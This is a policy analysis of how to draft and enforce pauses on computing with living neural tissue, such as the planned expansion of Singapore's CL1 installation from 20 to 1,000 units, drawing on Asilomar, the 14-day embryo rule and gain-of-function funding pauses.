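The 1975 meeting at the same conference centre ended the best-known voluntary pause in biology. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria.

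The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them, and the letter proposed an international meeting to discuss both. As far as anyone knows, laboratories respected the pause. At Asilomar, seven months after the letter, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions graded by risk, while the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

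It worked partly because it was narrow and led to a scheduled meeting. The scientists and their staff also had a personal reason to comply, since they were among the people most likely to catch a dangerous microbe. Organoid researchers run no such risk. A sealed laboratory can contain a microbe whose dangers nobody fully understands, but it can't protect tissue from its own pain. The nearest equivalent to containment for organoids would be to leave out the structures that might produce feeling.

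The 14-day rule for human embryos shows the strengths and weaknesses of a fixed line. A British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed it in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. Scientists may not keep an embryo alive outside the body past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak (an early sign of the body's main axis), whichever comes first. The law has no review date, so the limit stays until Parliament changes it.

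For about 25 years the 14-day rule barely constrained scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the 14-day limit from its list of prohibitions, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed extending it to 28 days. Scientists have meanwhile learned to build embryo-like models from stem cells, which the rule's drafters hadn't foreseen. Anyone can check a 14-day limit, which makes it easy to enforce and probably helped the public trust the research. But age is a less reliable measure of an organoid's development, because its cells can mature faster than its overall structure. A sleep-wake cycle would be a better marker, although harder to detect.

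The US government restricted gain-of-function research through funding rather than criminal law. In October 2014 it stopped funding new projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread among mammals through the air. It asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy, after advice from a biosecurity board and discussions at the National Academies. In December 2017, case-by-case review replaced the pause.

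The restriction initially affected 21 projects, and officials exempted ten of them before it ended. Some exemptions were sensible because scientists needed the experiments to prepare for outbreaks, but the number suggests that the original definition was too broad. The pause also didn't apply to privately funded work. The new system didn't settle the dispute, and a presidential order in May 2025 again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A similar pause on grants would affect many university organoid laboratories but have little effect on a company funded by investment and rental income.

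### Drafting rules for an expansion from 20 to 1,000 units

The Singapore installation is a good test of any proposed wording. According to The Straits Times' *Forget silicon chip servers, Singapore's newest data centre needs to be fed*, the partners use its 20 CL1 units for their own research and development. They plan to expand to as many as 1,000 units after regulatory approval and tests of energy efficiency and safety. The table gives six drafting choices, each with wording that would probably fail and a possible alternative.

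| Choice | Weak wording | Possible wording for Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Brain organoids" or "commercial data centres" | Living neural tissue connected to a computer, classified by its cell types, structure and age |
| Trigger | "Any risk of sentience" | Three-dimensional or midbrain tissue requires a review; a working brainstem stops its use for computing |
| Who decides | The partners' own ethics committee | Independent scientists judge the evidence, and a public authority decides what to do |
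| Review date | None | Before each phase of expansion, and at least once a year |
| Exit test | "Until we understand consciousness" | A named test or safeguard, and a date when the pause lapses unless the authority renews it |
| Borders | Machines located in Singapore | Also access that companies sell to customers in Singapore from machines abroad |

*Defining the target.* A licence for "1,000 CL1 units" would cover the boxes but not the tissue inside them. Each culture lives for six months at most, so a full installation would need at least 2,000 new ones a year, and their makeup may change. Rickie Patani, the neuroscientist who oversees the centre, told The Straits Times that the team wants to find out which combination of neurons and support cells works best and make the case for manufacturing it at scale. If the best combination were a more brain-like tissue, the operator could grow it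 in the same boxes. A rule should therefore require new approval whenever the type of tissue changes.

A restriction aimed at commerce would also be difficult to define. Cortical Labs' founder said at the launch that the prototype "shifts the conversation from research to commercial application", according to DayOne, although the machines are in a medical school. The Melbourne centre has about 20 paying customers, including universities and companies' research arms that experiment with robotics and gaming. Some customers are therefore paying to do research, and the university's research may lead to a product.

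A government that wanted to restrict only commercial computing could classify each unit by its use. Classifying the whole building as research or commerce would stop either all of the work or none of it. If 15 of the 20 units tested epilepsy drugs and five detected card fraud for a bank, the restriction would apply only to the five. The operator would have to record who used each unit, for what purpose and who paid, and inspectors would need access to those records to check that commercial work had not been relabelled as research.

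*Choosing the trigger.* A restriction triggered by signs of sentience would not prevent the expansion, because the present cultures aren't sentience candidates. Someone who fears a future industry needs a trigger based on scale, such as a pause at 100 units until a regulator is in place. The case for such a limit is political, because the operator and its customers would fight much harder to keep a large installation than a small one. At the Melbourne price of US$2,200 per unit per month, 20 fully rented units would bring in $528,000 a year and 1,000 would bring in $26.4 million. A limit on scale would also delay harmless machines, so it needs a short deadline.

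A limit on numbers is better justified for new types of tissue. The operator could run a small pilot, give outside scientists access to it, and expand only if those scientists found no warning signs. The expansion is due to happen in phases anyway, so reviews could take place between them. If the approving authority has the legal power to consider welfare, it could add these conditions to its tests of energy use and safety without waiting for a new law.

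*Who decides.* The university is a partner in the project, so its ethics committee shouldn't be the only judge. Scientists with no stake in the result should say whether a warning sign has appeared. How to respond is partly a question of values, for which Birch recommends a citizens' panel. Cambridge, Massachusetts, used a panel like this in 1976, when its city council paused some recombinant DNA research while a group of residents studied it. The residents, who weren't specialists in the field, recommended allowing the work with additional safeguards, and the city turned their advice into a local law. The panel took a few months, so an operator wouldn't have to wait years for public advice.

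*Setting the review date.* Cortical Labs launched the CL1 in March 2025 and had about 140 units running in two data centres by August 2026, so most of the industry's growth could happen between five-yearly reviews. Drafters must also decide what happens if nobody acts by the deadline. If the pause continues by default, officials can maintain it by doing nothing, as Parliament has done with the 14-day rule. If it lapses by default, the company can end it by delaying the review. One solution is a pause that lapses unless the authority renews it, but is extended automatically if the company has withheld data.

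*A pause should have end conditions that can be tested.* If a pause lasts "until we understand consciousness", nobody could show that its condition had been met. A pause on brainstem tissue could end if independent laboratories developed a reliable way to prevent distress in it, or showed that it lacked the mechanisms that made it a candidate for suffering. Drafters should also specify what happens if the results are bad. For example, the pause could become a permanent ban on computing with that tissue, while medical researchers could still apply for licences.

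The research needed to end the pause will require funding. A 5 per cent levy on the rent from 1,000 units would raise about $1.3 million a year. In about a year and a half, that would cover a project the size of UC Santa Cruz's $1.9 million effort to develop organoid benchmarks. But a complete halt would eliminate the rent and therefore the levy, so the government would have to find the money elsewhere. The restriction should also exempt the experiments needed to develop the tests, with strict limits on how much tissue scientists may use.

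*Enforcing it across borders.* Customers rent CL1 units over the internet, so if Singapore stopped its machines, a user there could switch to units in Melbourne almost at once. In 2019 Singapore paused the construction of conventional data centres because of their demand for electricity and water. Operators, including DayOne, then part of the Chinese company GDS, built many of them across the border in Johor, Malaysia, instead. The pause relieved Singapore's grid, as intended, but moving a culture that could suffer to another country would make no difference to its suffering.

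A restriction that covered purchases as well as machines would help, because Singapore could then forbid local companies to rent restricted tissue abroad. An agreement between Singapore and Australia would do more, since Cortical Labs' two data centres are in those countries. Such an agreement should be much easier than coordinating organoid research, which goes on in hundreds of laboratories around the world. The Nuffield Council wants British tissue banks to refuse foreign requests for uses that would break British law or ethical standards. Refusals might restrain a laboratory that needs rare patient tissue, but not a company that can make stem cells from a volunteer's blood.

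### Signs that a restriction is failing

A restriction can look successful on paper because the machines it names have stopped. Officials should also watch for the following:

- *Relocation.* Rentals abroad rise as local ones fall, or a company opens a site in a country without rules.
- *Relabelling.* Laboratories stop calling their tissue "organoids", or customers become "collaborators", while the cells and the payments stay the same.
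- *A pause with no research to end it.* A year has gone by and no one has received funding or permission to work on the exit test.
- *Triggers that never fire because nobody tests.* Companies report no warning signs but can't show which methods they used or how many cultures they examined.
- *Exemptions that keep growing.* If officials exempt half of the projects, as they nearly did with gain-of-function research, they should narrow the definition.
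- *More animal experiments.* Laboratories replace the paused organoids with mice.

Each sign calls for a different correction. Relocation is a reason to seek an agreement with the other country or to regulate purchases, while a lack of research is a reason to provide money and permits. Officials need a baseline to recognise most of these changes, so they must count units, tissue types, customers and laboratory animals before the restriction begins. Britain couldn't produce such a count for organoids today, because it has no national register and laboratories don't have to log their basic research.
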